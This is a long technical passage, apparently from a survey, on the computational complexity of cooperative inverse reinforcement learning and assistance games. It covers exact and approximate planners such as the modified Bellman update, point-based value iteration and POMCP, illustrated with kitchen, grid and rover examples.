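Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the gain as an exponential decrease in complexity compared with general Dec-POMDPs, which Bernstein and colleagues had shown to be NEXP-complete. This comparison holds for how complexity grows with the horizon. In a general Dec-POMDP, the number of possible private histories multiplies at every step, and so do the coordinator's possible hidden states and decision rules. In a CIRL game, the numbers of hidden states and decision rules stay the same however long the game runs, provided the world itself does not grow. But the number of decision rules is still exponential in |Θ|. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded in 2016 that the reduced problem "may still be very challenging", since POMDPs are hard in their own right and this one has a much larger action space. Ten years later, Lazarski and Fernández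 Fisac still judged POMDP planning too demanding for the reduction to be used on practical problems.

Theorem 1 compares CIRL games with general Dec-POMDPs but does not place them in a complexity class. Reducing a CIRL game to a POMDP does not show that CIRL games are PSPACE-complete, even though finite-horizon POMDPs are. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) lists the POMDP result among those that hold when the input gives the model explicitly, with every state and action written out. Written out this way, the coordinator POMDP is exponentially longer than the CIRL game it came from, so a method that needs memory polynomial in the length of the POMDP may need memory exponential in the length of the game.

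The long list of actions does not prove that CIRL games lie outside PSPACE, either. Each decision rule has only one entry per value of θ, so over a short horizon a planner could try the rules one at a time and reuse the same memory, much as in the POMDP proof. That would show only that the problem is in PSPACE, and completeness also requires a proof of hardness.

The obvious routes to such a proof fail. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) extends a hardness result from POMDPs to multi-agent games by adding a dummy agent with only one action. In a CIRL game, a human with only one action could tell the robot nothing about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot acting alone, with nothing more to learn, does best by maximising the average reward under its belief. Because the robot sees the world state, its problem is then an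 MDP, which is easy to solve. The hardness proof for hidden-goal MDPs does not carry over directly either, because it relies on a human who acts at random under a fixed rule, and the planner of a CIRL game would replace that rule with a more informative one.

*Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* proves that finding the best joint policy for two agents is at least NP-hard even if they share all their information with a one-step delay. That result covers Dec-POMDPs in general. For assistance games specifically, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved in 2026 that even a single round is NP-hard to approximate beyond a certain accuracy. A multi-step CIRL game can contain such a round, so it is at least NP-hard to solve exactly. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof that the multi-step game is complete for PSPACE or any other class.

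## How reward features inflate the problem

The kitchen has a short list of recipes, and each new recipe adds one value to the parameter set Θ. Many wishes do not come as a list. Someone who sends a robot across a garden may care how close it gets to the flower beds, the pond and the washing line, and care about each to a different degree. A common way to model this is to describe every world state by a few numbers, called features, and to give each feature a weight:

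R(s; θ) = φ(s)·θ = φ₁(s)θ₁ + φ₂(s)θ₂ + … + φ_d(s)θ_d.

Here φ(s) lists the values of the d features in state s, and the reward parameter θ lists their d weights. A positive weight means the person wants more of that feature, and a negative weight means she wants to avoid it. Early IRL used only linear rewards of this kind. *Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses both a linear reward and a small neural network to plan paths for vehicles that share a road.

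Each feature in a linear reward adds only one weight to θ, but it multiplies the number of possible values of θ that the planner has to consider. If there are d features and each weight can take k levels, then |Θ| = k^d.

### Decision rules

Each of the coordinator's decision rules assigns the human an action for each value of θ, so there are |Aᴴ|^(k^d) rules, which is doubly exponential in the number of features. Suppose the human has five actions and each weight is −1, 0 or 1. Three features give 27 parameter values and 5²⁷ decision rules, about 7 × 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a billion rules per second would need about 240 years to check them all for a single step from a single state. Ten features give 59,049 parameter values and about 10^41,273 rules.

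Coarser weights do not help much. If each weight can only be −1 or 1, ten features still give 1,024 parameter values and about 10^716 rules. With three possible values per weight, adding a fourth feature triples the number of parameter values and therefore cubes the number of rules.

The planner has the most rules to consider at the first step. The human's actions then rule out some values of θ, and later rules need no entries for those values. If her first action splits the 27 values as evenly as possible, at most six remain, which leaves at most 5⁶ = 15,625 rules. With ten features, the same kind of split can leave 11,810 values and about 10^8,255 rules.

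More features can also require a longer game. A human with five actions can distinguish at most 5ᵗ values of θ in t steps, so she needs at least three steps to single out one of 27 values and seven to single out one of 59,049. The robot may not need to know θ exactly, however, since many values can call for the same behaviour. The number of decision rules measures the work of a planner that tries them all, but a planner that could group such values would have less to do.

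### Beliefs

A planner that avoided the decision rules would still have to deal with the robot's belief. Beliefs vary continuously, so one approach is to compute the value of acting from a regular grid of beliefs and to interpolate between them. If there are n parameter values and the probabilities move in steps of 1/M, the grid has

(M + n − 1)! / (M! (n − 1)!)

points, according to *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011). With steps of 0.01, a belief over two values has 101 grid points, a belief over five has about 4.6 million, and a belief over ten has about 4.3 × 10¹². The 27 values from three features need about 6 × 10²⁶ points. For ten features, the grid has about 10^319 points and is still too coarse. A robot that considers all 59,049 values equally likely gives each a probability of about 0.000017, which steps of 0.01 cannot express.

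A planner can save a great deal of computation by using the fact that only θ is hidden. In the two-step kitchen, a general POMDP method would track a belief over all 70 combinations of pot and recipe, and a grid with steps of 0.01 would have about 3 × 10⁴⁸ points. Because the robot can see the pot, a planner can instead keep a separate grid over the two recipes for each of the 35 pots, which takes 35 × 101 = 3,535 points. Malik and colleagues note that this saving is independent of their own, so a planner can use both.

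A solver can also skip beliefs that never occur. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) separates the "curse of dimensionality", in which the grid grows exponentially with the number of states, from the "curse of history", in which the number of reachable beliefs grows exponentially with the horizon. If the human has five actions and every action has a deterministic effect, a given plan leads to at most 125 different beliefs after three steps, however many features there are. After ten steps, the limit is about 9.8 million.

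Point-based methods use this by planning only for a sample of beliefs. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) reports that, for the problems studied until then, a sample on the order of the number of states was usually enough, though in the worst case the number of beliefs needed grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Even the usual case takes a lot of computation in a CIRL game, because the coordinator's hidden states include θ. On a map of 100 cells, ten features with three levels each give 5.9 million hidden states.

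Storing a single belief also becomes a problem. A computer can easily store a list of 59,049 probabilities, but twenty features would need a list of about 3.5 billion. A separate distribution for each feature would need only 60 numbers, and games with very many goals depend on some factoring of this kind. However, separate distributions cannot record links between features. If the human walks past the pond to get to the flower beds, the robot learns that she gives the beds more weight than the pond, but it may not learn either weight.

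### World states

The number of world states matters even when the robot knows θ. A robot alone on a 10 × 10 grid can be in 100 states. Each door that may be open or shut doubles this number, and each box that can stand in any cell multiplies it by 100, so adding three boxes gives 100 million states. A real robot's position varies continuously, so it has infinitely many states.

One of the kitchen games that Malik and colleagues solved had about 10¹⁰ states. They found that extra ingredients slowed the exact methods much more than extra recipes did. An extra ingredient enlarges the pot's state and gives each player another action. In a kitchen with two recipes and two ingredients, adding a third recipe multiplies the number of two-step coordinator plans by 81. Adding a third ingredient instead multiplies it by about 2,000, to 64⁵, or about 1.1 billion.

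The table compares the three costs for a 10 × 10 grid where only the robot moves, with five human actions and three levels per weight.

| | 3 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter values | 27 | 59,049 |
| Decision rules | about 7 × 10¹⁸ | about 10^41,273 |
| Belief grid points for each world state, in steps of 0.01 | about 6 × 10²⁶ | about 10^319 |
| World states | 100 | 100 |

These factors multiply, so a method can remove a very large one and still leave too much to compute. In the grid method, the work for one step of planning grows with the number of grid points times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Sampling beliefs does not reduce the number of decision rules. Conversely, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider planning over beliefs intractable while a robot is running, even with later methods that remove an exponential factor from the computation.

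### A game in two phases

In the 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran an experiment with up to ten features. They made it feasible by restricting the game to an apprenticeship game with two phases. In the learning phase, the human and the robot take turns acting, and the robot can learn about θ. In the deployment phase, the robot acts alone.

Once alone, the robot only has to maximise the average reward under its belief, and with a linear reward that average depends only on the average weights:

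Σ_θ b(θ) φ(s)·θ = φ(s)·θ̄, where θ̄ = Σ_θ b(θ) θ.

For ten features, the robot needs ten averages instead of 59,049 probabilities. This shortcut works only because the robot has finished learning. A weight equally likely to be −1 or 1 has the same average as one that is certainly 0, but a robot that could still learn from the human would have a reason to find out more only about the first.

The office-supplies example from the first section is the smallest apprenticeship game, with one action per phase. Its parameter θ can be any number from 0 to 1, so the human has infinitely many possible decision rules. It is still the one game in the paper that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solved exhaustively, which was feasible because each player has only three actions. A robot policy assigns one of three responses to each of the human's three actions, so there are 3³ = 27 policies, and the human's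 best choice against each is easy to work out.

Under the best of these policies, the robot answers two staples with 90 staples, two paperclips with 90 paperclips, and one of each with 50 of each. The human is then choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each item, and 92 paperclips in total, which are worth

92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ.

The middle option is worth the most when θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, which gives the thresholds in the first section. Teaching helps only a little on average in this game. If every θ is equally likely, the optimal pair earns about 69.27, compared with 69 if the human considers only her own turn. The gain is largest at θ = 0.5, where switching from two of one item to one of each raises the total from 46 to 51.

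### Teaching a robot on a grid

The main experiment was a navigation task on a two-dimensional grid. In the first half of the game, a simulated human steered the robot from the middle of the map while the robot's program observed the path. The program then started from a random cell and had to collect reward by itself. Each feature measured closeness to one point on the map, and both players knew where these points were. The prior over each weight was uniform from −1 to 1, so Θ was infinite here too, and the three levels above are a coarse approximation of it.

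Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fixed the robot's learning method in advance. They used maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that a person with parameter θ follows a path τ with probability proportional to

exp(λ φ(τ)·θ),

where φ(τ) adds up the features along the path and λ says how close to optimal the person is. The method looks for weights under which the expected feature totals match those of the observed path. In the deployment phase, the robot maximised the reward given by its estimate.

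With the robot fixed, the remaining question is how the human should demonstrate. An exact best response would still require planning over the world state, θ and the robot's belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it with a rule that chooses the path τ with the highest value of

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward along the demonstration. In the second, φ_θ is the list of feature totals the robot would expect from a person with parameter θ, so the term penalizes the human for a path that looks untypical of her true wishes. The number η, chosen by cross-validation before the game, sets how much reward she will give up to inform the robot. Ideally, the penalty would measure how much reward the robot later loses by learning from this path. That loss takes a lot of computation to find, so the penalty uses the squared distance instead.

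Suppose each step on one patch of the map is worth 1 and each step on another is worth 0.9. One path spends eight steps on the better patch and earns 8, while a second spends four steps there and three on the other patch and earns 6.7. If the robot would expect totals of 4 steps on the better patch and 3.5 on the other, the squared distance from those totals is 28.25 for the first path and 0.25 for the second. The human takes the first path when η = 0 but switches to the second once η exceeds about 0.046, which shows the robot that both patches are good.

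The paper shows the same pattern on one of its maps. An expert demonstration went straight to the area of highest reward and stayed there, and the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The instructive demonstration visited both areas of high reward, and the robot inferred a reward much closer to the true one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two kinds of demonstration with three features and with ten, using 500 randomly drawn reward parameters. Their main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true value. They also measured the distance between the inferred and true rewards, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions of paths expected under each, which is 0 if the distributions are identical. Lower is better on all three measures. The original paper plots the scores, and Hadfield-Menell's 2021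 dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, lists them.

| Features | Demonstration | Regret | KL divergence | Distance between rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Expert | 11.3 | 5.53 | 9.7 |
| 3 | Instructive | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Expert | 16.1 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| 10 | Instructive | 4.3 | 2.4 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations did significantly better on every measure (p < 0.0001). They almost eliminated regret with three features and reduced it by about three quarters with ten, although with ten the distance between the inferred and true rewards fell by only about an eighth. The robot apparently learned enough about the places that mattered to act well, even though much of its reward estimate stayed wrong. Instructive demonstrations improved KL divergence and the distance between rewards more with three features than with ten, which Hadfield-Menell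 and colleagues took as evidence that three features are easier to teach.

In a further experiment that varied λ, teaching worked best when the robot expected the human to be somewhat noisy. If λ is 0, the robot assumes that she moves at random, so it learns nothing from her. If λ is very large, it assumes that she always takes the best path, and since many reward parameters share the same best path, she cannot show the robot which one is hers.

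The experiment avoided all three difficulties. The program computed a path for the actual θ and needed no decision rule for other values. The robot estimated a single set of weights, so it had no belief to plan over, and the world was a small map.

Nobody computed an optimal policy pair for the grid, so the experiment has no optimal value for comparison and cannot show why a regret of 4.3 remained with ten features. The regret could come from the difficulty of conveying ten weights in one path, from the approximate teaching method that Hadfield-Menell calls heuristic, or from the robot interpreting the human's path as a noisy expert's even when she was teaching.

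## The update that removes the human's decision rules from the search

Two years after the grid experiment, Malik and colleagues found a way to compute optimal policy pairs without listing the human's decision rules. Their method relies on the human knowing θ and everything the robot knows. If she also knows how the robot will respond to each of her actions, she can work out which action is best. A planner can therefore calculate her best action separately for each value of θ, instead of searching through tables that combine her choices for every value.

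### Conditional plans and their values

Exact value iteration works backwards from the horizon and stores its results as conditional plans. A conditional plan σ = (aᴿ, v) consists of an action aᴿ for the robot to take now and a further plan v(aᴴ) for each action aᴴ that the human may take in the meantime. In one plan for the two-step kitchen, the robot adds meat first. At the second step, it adds tomatoes if the human added bread, waits if she added meat, and adds bread otherwise.

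Every plan has an α-vector, which lists what the plan earns in each combination of world state and θ. In the two-step kitchen, with 35 pots and two recipes, the list has 70 entries. The robot sees the pot s but not θ, so it weights the entries for that pot by its belief:

Σ_θ b(θ) α_σ(s, θ).

Suppose a plan earns 1 if the human wants a sandwich and 0 if she wants soup. Its expected value is 1/2 for a robot with no idea which she wants, and 0.9 for a robot that is 90% sure she wants the sandwich. The plan's α-vector lists its value in each case, here (1, 0), and weighting those values by the robot's belief gives the expected value. Sondik showed in 1971 that, for any finite horizon, a finite set of α-vectors gives the optimal value at all of the infinitely many possible beliefs.

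A Bellman update, or backup, computes the α-vectors for one time step from those for the next. In the coordinator POMDP, each plan also includes a decision rule δᴴ for the human, and the standard update is

α(s, θ) = R(s, δᴴ(θ), aᴿ; θ) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ given s, δᴴ(θ), aᴿ) α_{v(δᴴ(θ))}(s′, θ).

The planner builds one such vector for every combination of δᴴ, aᴿ and v. But the entry for a sandwich depends only on what the human does if she wants a sandwich. Changing the rule's instruction for soup doesn't affect that entry, so the planner can choose the two instructions separately.

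### The human's own calculation

Once the planner has fixed the robot's plan σ, it can compute what the team will earn if the human takes a given action. This is the action's Q-value:

Q(s, θ, aᴴ, σ) = R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ given s, aᴴ, aᴿ) α_{v(aᴴ)}(s′, θ).

Everything on the right is already available, because the planner works backwards and has computed the later α-vectors. A rational human who wants θ picks the action with the highest Q-value, so the modified update is

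α_σ(s, θ) = max over aᴴ of Q(s, θ, aᴴ, σ).

The robot follows the plan described above, starting from an empty pot, and adds meat at the first step. The table shows the result of each possible first action by the human if she then makes the best choice at the second step.

| Human's first action | Pot after one step | Robot's second action | Q if she wants a sandwich | Q if she wants soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
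| Bread | Bread, meat | Tomatoes | 0 | 1 |
| Meat | Two meat | Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Tomatoes | Meat, tomatoes | Bread | 0 | 1 |
| Wait | Meat | Bread | 1 | 0 |

If she wants a sandwich, she should wait and then add bread. If she wants soup, she can start with either bread or tomatoes and finish with tomatoes. The highest value in each of the last two columns is 1, so the plan's α-vector has a 1 for both recipes at the empty pot, and the plan is worth 1 whatever the robot believes.

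The standard update would combine this one robot plan with all 16 decision rules. Of the 16 resulting vectors, only two have a 1 for both recipes, two have a 1 for the sandwich alone, six have a 1 for soup alone, and six have no 1 at all. The modified update finds the best pair of entries by comparing four numbers for each recipe, eight in all.

The table also shows why the human may wait to signal that she wants a sandwich, as she does in the solution Malik and colleagues computed. They explain that adding an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot, and under this plan the robot would respond to bread by adding tomatoes.

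But waiting is just one of several conventions that work equally well in this kitchen. Of the 256 two-step robot plans that start with meat, 88 earn 1 for both recipes. In 24 of these, the human can successfully ask for a sandwich only by waiting. In the other 64, the robot responds to bread by adding more bread or waiting, so the human can start her sandwich with bread.

### Why the result is still optimal

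Malik and colleagues state as a theorem that value iteration with the modified update computes an optimal policy for any CIRL game. For a fixed robot plan, choosing the best human action for every θ makes every entry of the α-vector as large as possible. No other decision rule can do better at any belief, so the planner can safely discard the others. The planner then compares all the robot's plans, each paired with the human's best response to it, and one of these pairs must be optimal.

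The alternating search can get stuck because it considers only the robot's best response to the human's current policy. With this update, the planner considers every robot plan, including plans that would work badly if the human kept her current policy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues later used the same step in their one-round games, where they paired each assistant policy with the human's best response to it and searched only over assistant policies.

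### A human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues obtained their reduction for a human who follows the optimal policy exactly. Malik and colleagues relax this by replacing the maximum with an average over the human's possible actions,

α_σ(s, θ) = Σ_aᴴ π(aᴴ given Q) · Q(s, θ, aᴴ, σ),

where π gives the probability of each action as a function of the Q-values. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ). The human chooses at random if β is 0, and she comes closer to always taking the best action as β grows.

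Suppose β is 5 and the robot follows the plan in the table. At the second step, one action finishes the meal and three do not, so the human chooses correctly with probability e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3), or about 0.98. If she wants a sandwich, waiting at the first step is worth 0.98 rather than 1, so she waits with probability 0.978. The sandwich entry becomes 0.978 × 0.98, or about 0.96. The soup entry is slightly higher, about 0.97, because two first actions are suitable. If β is 1, the same plan succeeds less than a quarter of the time.

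The optimality theorem does not extend automatically to this version, because its proof relies on the maximum. Value iteration saves memory by pruning, or discarding a plan if other plans do at least as well at every belief. A better response to one of the human's actions can never make the team worse off if she is rational, but it can if she is noisy.

Suppose β is 5 and the human has two actions, worth 1 and 0. She picks the good one 99.3% of the time, so the team earns 0.993 on average. If the robot improves its response to the bad action so that the action is worth 0.5, she picks it more often, and the average falls to 0.962. The worse response earns more overall because it makes her less likely to pick the bad action. A planner that prunes that response may therefore discard part of the robot's best policy.

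### Beliefs that depend on policies

Any planner for these games also has to deal with a circularity, which is easier to see when the human is noisy. What the robot learns from an action depends on how likely the human was to take it under each θ. Her choice depends on how the robot will respond, and the robot's response depends on what it has learned. Control theorists call this mutual dependence of strategies and beliefs "signalling", and *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information* (2018) treats it for teams in general. A hidden-goal MDP avoids the circularity because the human's policy is given in advance.

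A year before the modified update, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, dealt with the circularity by looking for a fixed point. They assumed a Boltzmann-rational human who sees the robot's action before choosing her own. Their two conditions are

π(aᴴ given s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)) and b′(θ) ∝ π(aᴴ given s, b, aᴿ; θ) · b(θ).

The first condition gives the human's policy in terms of Q, and the second gives the robot's new belief in terms of that policy. But Q includes future rewards, which depend on the new belief, so both conditions must hold at the same time. Fisac and colleagues solved for a fixed point that satisfies both at every step, working backwards from the horizon.

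A fixed point need not be unique, so the coordination problem remains. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Both the natural pairing of buttons and objects and the reversed one satisfy the equations.

They tested the idea on ChefWorld, a small cooking task with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Spinach can be absent or chopped, tomatoes can be absent, chopped or puréed, and bread can be absent, sliced or toasted, so the food has 18 possible states. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Both players can slice and chop, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread.

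In one scenario, the human wants soup, but the robot believes she probably wants salad. On the second turn, she waits. A robot that expects to be taught infers that she wants soup, since someone who wanted salad would have added spinach to make that clear. A robot that uses standard IRL sees the same actions but assumes she is acting as if it already knew her goal, so it doesn't infer that she wants soup.

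Fisac and colleagues also solved games with four recipes, in which the robot started with no idea which one the human wanted. The table gives the probability of making the right meal.

| Human behaviour | Standard IRL | Fixed-point solution |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Boltzmann, β = 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Boltzmann, β = 5 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Perfectly rational | 0.71 | 1.00 |

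Teaching helps little when the human is very noisy, because a robot can learn little from erratic actions even if it expects to be taught. But at β = 5, teaching more than doubles the success rate.

For the soup-or-salad scenario, Fisac and colleagues used value iteration on a finite set of beliefs. Even with four recipes, a grid in probability steps of 0.01 would have 176,851 points for each state of the food. Malik and colleagues objected that this method lacks the optimality guarantee of their exact algorithm and does not scale as well as their approximate ones. They also pointed out that it assumes the human is Boltzmann-rational, whereas their update works for any human whose action probabilities depend on her Q-values.

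The modified update needs no fixed point. A conditional plan specifies what the robot will do after bread, whatever the robot then believes, so the planner can compute the human's best action without knowing the robot's belief. "Bread means soup" and "bread means a sandwich" correspond to different robot plans. The planner uses the belief only at the end, when it weights each plan's entries by the prior and picks the plan with the highest total. If several conventions tie, the planner can pick any of them.

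### What the update saves

Malik and colleagues prove that the modified update reduces the time and memory needed for one step of value iteration by a factor on the order of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|, the number of decision rules. The planner now searches over only |Aᴿ| actions, regardless of how many values θ can take. In the ten-feature example from the previous section, with five human actions, it compares five numbers for each of 59,049 parameter values instead of searching through 10^41,273 rules. The work still grows in proportion to |Θ|, and therefore exponentially with the number of features.

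The reduction grows with the number of steps. In the kitchen with two ingredients and two recipes, removing the nine decision rules divides the number of two-step plans by 9⁴ = 6,561, leaving 81.

In their first experiment, Malik and colleagues compared the two updates in kitchens with two ingredients. The table lists both updates' running times and the number of two-step plans the standard update would have to consider before pruning.

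| Recipes | Two-step plans, standard update | Time, standard update | Time, modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 531,441 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | about 43 million | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | about 3.5 billion | Out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | about 2.8 × 10¹¹ | Out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | about 2.3 × 10¹³ | Out of memory | 0.31 s |

The modified update has 81 two-step plans in every row. It was about 60 times as fast as the unmodified one with two recipes and about 3,500 times as fast with three. These speedups exceed the single-step factors of 9 and 27, as expected if the saving compounds. Its running time grew a little more than fourfold from two recipes to six, because adding recipes adds entries to each α-vector.

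### What still grows

The modified update removes the human's decision rules but keeps the robot's conditional plans. If Γ is the set of plans for the next step, the robot can combine any of its actions with any assignment of those plans to the human's actions. The number of plans for the current step, before pruning, is therefore

|Aᴿ| · |Γ|^|Aᴴ|.

*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) gives the same formula for POMDPs in general, with the number of observations in the exponent. In a CIRL game, the robot's observations are the human's actions.

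| Steps | Three actions each | Four actions each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 81 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 1,594,323 | about 4.4 × 10¹² |
| 4 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | about 1.5 × 10⁵¹ |

These numbers grow doubly exponentially with the horizon. The case with three steps and four actions per step corresponds to a kitchen with three ingredients. Its pot can hold up to six units, which allows 84 combinations, so with two recipes each α-vector has 168 entries. Storing all 4.4 trillion vectors at eight bytes per entry would take about six petabytes, and the computer in the experiment had 16 gigabytes.

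The formula explains why extra ingredients slowed the exact methods more than extra recipes did. Adding an ingredient increases both |Aᴿ| and the exponent |Aᴴ|. Going from two ingredients to three multiplies the number of two-step plans by about 13 and the number of three-step plans by almost three million. Adding a recipe lengthens the α-vectors but adds no plans. Even so, the modified update took about five seconds to solve the three-ingredient kitchen, on which the standard update had timed out.

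Pruning helps, but to check whether a plan is redundant, a planner may have to solve an optimisation problem with one variable for every state and one constraint for every plan. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* reports that with clever pruning the number of α-vectors often appears to grow only singly exponentially with the horizon. Even so, *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* calls exact methods infeasible for problems with many actions and observations.

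Randomness in the world would increase the computation required. In the kitchen, the two players' actions determine the pot's next state, so a plan only needs to branch on what the human does. If chance also affected the next state, the robot might need a different continuation for each possible state, which would increase the exponent.

### Sampling beliefs instead of covering them all

Malik and colleagues also adapted two approximate methods. The first, point-based value iteration, keeps at most one α-vector for each belief in a sample, so the number of vectors does not explode from step to step. They state a bound on its error,

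(R_max − R_min) · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards, and ε is the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest sampled one. Standard point-based value iteration has a bound of the same form. It becomes tight only with very dense samples. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.95, the bound is 400ε, so a guarantee of being within 0.1 of the optimum requires an ε of 0.00025.

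The adaptation also has a difficulty that ordinary POMDPs lack. An ordinary POMDP planner can pick the best continuation for each observation separately, because the probability of an observation does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. In a CIRL game, the human chooses her action by comparing all the robot's continuations, so continuations selected separately may be inconsistent with each other. The published update rule still selects them separately for each human action. Choosing them jointly for a single belief has the same form as the NP-hard one-round problem of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues.

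The adapted method did well on the kitchen task, where Malik and colleagues gave both versions an hour of computation. With three or four ingredients, both reached the maximum value of 0.9025, which is 0.95² and so consistent with a guaranteed reward of 1 discounted over two steps. The adapted version also reached 0.9025 with five, six and seven ingredients, while the standard version found nothing better than 0 with five. When they raised the number of recipes to four instead, the adapted version earned about 0.68 and the standard version about 0.45.

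### Searching a tree of possible games

The second approximate method, partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP), simulates many possible games and builds a tree of the action sequences. It spends more of its simulations on promising actions but still tries the others. Because it samples states instead of listing them, it can handle very large state spaces. Having many actions is a problem, because each one adds a branch at every decision, and the coordinator's decision rules make the tree extremely wide.

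The adapted version branches only on the robot's and the human's actions. At each node in the tree, it keeps a running estimate of the value of each human action for each θ, and it chooses the human's action using the estimates for the θ in the current simulation. According to a theorem in the paper, the value it computes converges to the optimum as the number of simulations grows, provided that the search explores enough.

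Malik and colleagues compared the adapted method with standard POMCP and with FV-POMCP, a tree-search method for teams whose members can all observe each other's behaviour. With two recipes and 30,000 simulations for each method, standard POMCP did poorly when there were more than four ingredients. FV-POMCP did better, but its results varied widely. Only the adapted method solved the game with six or seven ingredients. It also converged fastest in a longer run of 500,000 simulations with six ingredients.

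The advantage was less clear with four recipes and four ingredients. The adapted method earned 0.631 ± 0.221 on average, compared with 0.511 ± 0.124 for FV-POMCP and 0.429 ± 0.183 for standard POMCP. The methods ranked in the same order, but their ranges overlapped considerably.

In a second task, RockSample, the human controls a Mars rover during working hours, and the rover moves by itself for the rest of the day. Some types of rock are scientifically more valuable than others, and only the human knows their values. Malik and colleagues used a 5 × 5 grid with four rocks, each of which the rover could sample once. On each turn, the rover first moved itself up to a fixed number of steps, and the human then moved it a fixed number of steps. The rover could stay where it was to wait for more information, but the human had to move it.

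Letting the robot move two steps instead of one raised its number of actions from 5 to 13, and both comparison methods then ran out of memory almost immediately. When each player could move two steps, the adapted method found a policy within two hours. Malik and colleagues call this policy optimal, although their convergence theorem guarantees optimality only in the limit.

They also stress that their kitchen game has about 10¹⁰ states, but this is a poor measure of the game's difficulty. The state records the amount of each ingredient, so the number of conceivable states grows very quickly with the number of ingredients, but most of them may never occur. For example, in a two-step kitchen with seven ingredients, the players can produce only 330 different pots. And tree search visits only the states that come up in its simulations.

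The horizon, or number of steps, was a tighter limit. Malik and colleagues wanted to vary it as well as the number of recipes in their pilot with human participants. But they could solve the longer games only with tree search, which did not guarantee that the policies would be optimal or even equally good from one run to the next, so they kept the horizon at two.

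## Easier problems solved in its place

Between 2015 and 2024, researchers who wanted a robot to help with tasks larger than a two-step kitchen task often changed the problem instead of improving the solver. Some took the human's policy as given. Others let the robot assume that its uncertainty would soon end, trained both players by trial and error, added language as evidence, or dropped goals altogether. These changes make the computation easier, but the resulting robot policy is part of an optimal pair only by luck or in special cases.

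### A human who follows a fixed rule

The simplest change is to keep the human model fixed, which leaves the robot with an ordinary POMDP. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) calls this an assistance POMDP. It credits *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and colleagues, 2020) with showing that solving it gives the robot's best response to that human.

Fixing the human's policy saves computation beyond the 2018 update, which had already reduced the planner's options to the robot's own actions. The human's actions no longer depend on the robot's future plans, so the planner can choose the robot's response to each one separately, which it can't do in a CIRL game. Any standard POMDP solver or reinforcement learning algorithm can then solve the problem.

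The simplification removes the search for a better way to teach. A designer could write a teaching habit into the model, such as starting every soup with tomatoes, but would then have to find the habit that the planner used to find.

The robot can still plan to learn, however. Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, gave an example on the podcast TalkRL. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is out and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, and all three pies have the same crust. The robot's best plan is to make the crust, wait for Alice, ask her which filling she wants, and add it. Suppose the crust takes an hour, the filling takes twenty minutes and Alice gets home in an hour. The pie is then ready in 80 minutes. A robot that has to finish learning what she wants before it does anything else needs 140 minutes.

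Shah contrasted this with reward learning, in which one module estimates the reward and another acts on the estimate. The 2016 apprenticeship game is divided the same way, into a learning phase and a deployment phase. According to Shah, alternating between the modules, say ten steps of learning and then ten of acting, doesn't solve the problem because the two still don't communicate. A robot that plans its learning and acting together can skip questions whose answers will never matter, such as where Alice would want to hide from Martians. It can also learn from her as she goes about her day, and fetch a mixing bowl when it sees her collecting ingredients.

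The paper's argument is about optimal robots, and Shah said that it set aside how to obtain one. Fixing the human's behavior removes the second player from the planning problem, but the robot must still track a belief over a large Θ, which Shah called computationally intractable.

A fixed model of the human can also be wrong. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studied a person who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from experience how much she likes each one. The robot sees what she chooses but not how much she enjoyed it. The researchers simulated several ways a person might learn, trained a separate recurrent neural network (one with a memory) to assist each, and averaged the results over 100,000 simulated runs. With the correct human model, assistance reduced the losses of all four kinds of suboptimal learner. When the robot instead assumed that the person already knew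 her preferences and made occasional mistakes, the results could be worse than with no robot.

Planning was difficult here too, although the human was fixed. One of the researchers recalled in *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later* that the first obstacle was finding the optimal robot policy. The robot had to infer the human's current beliefs, which depended on everything she had experienced, whereas in most CIRL games it has to infer only a few numbers.

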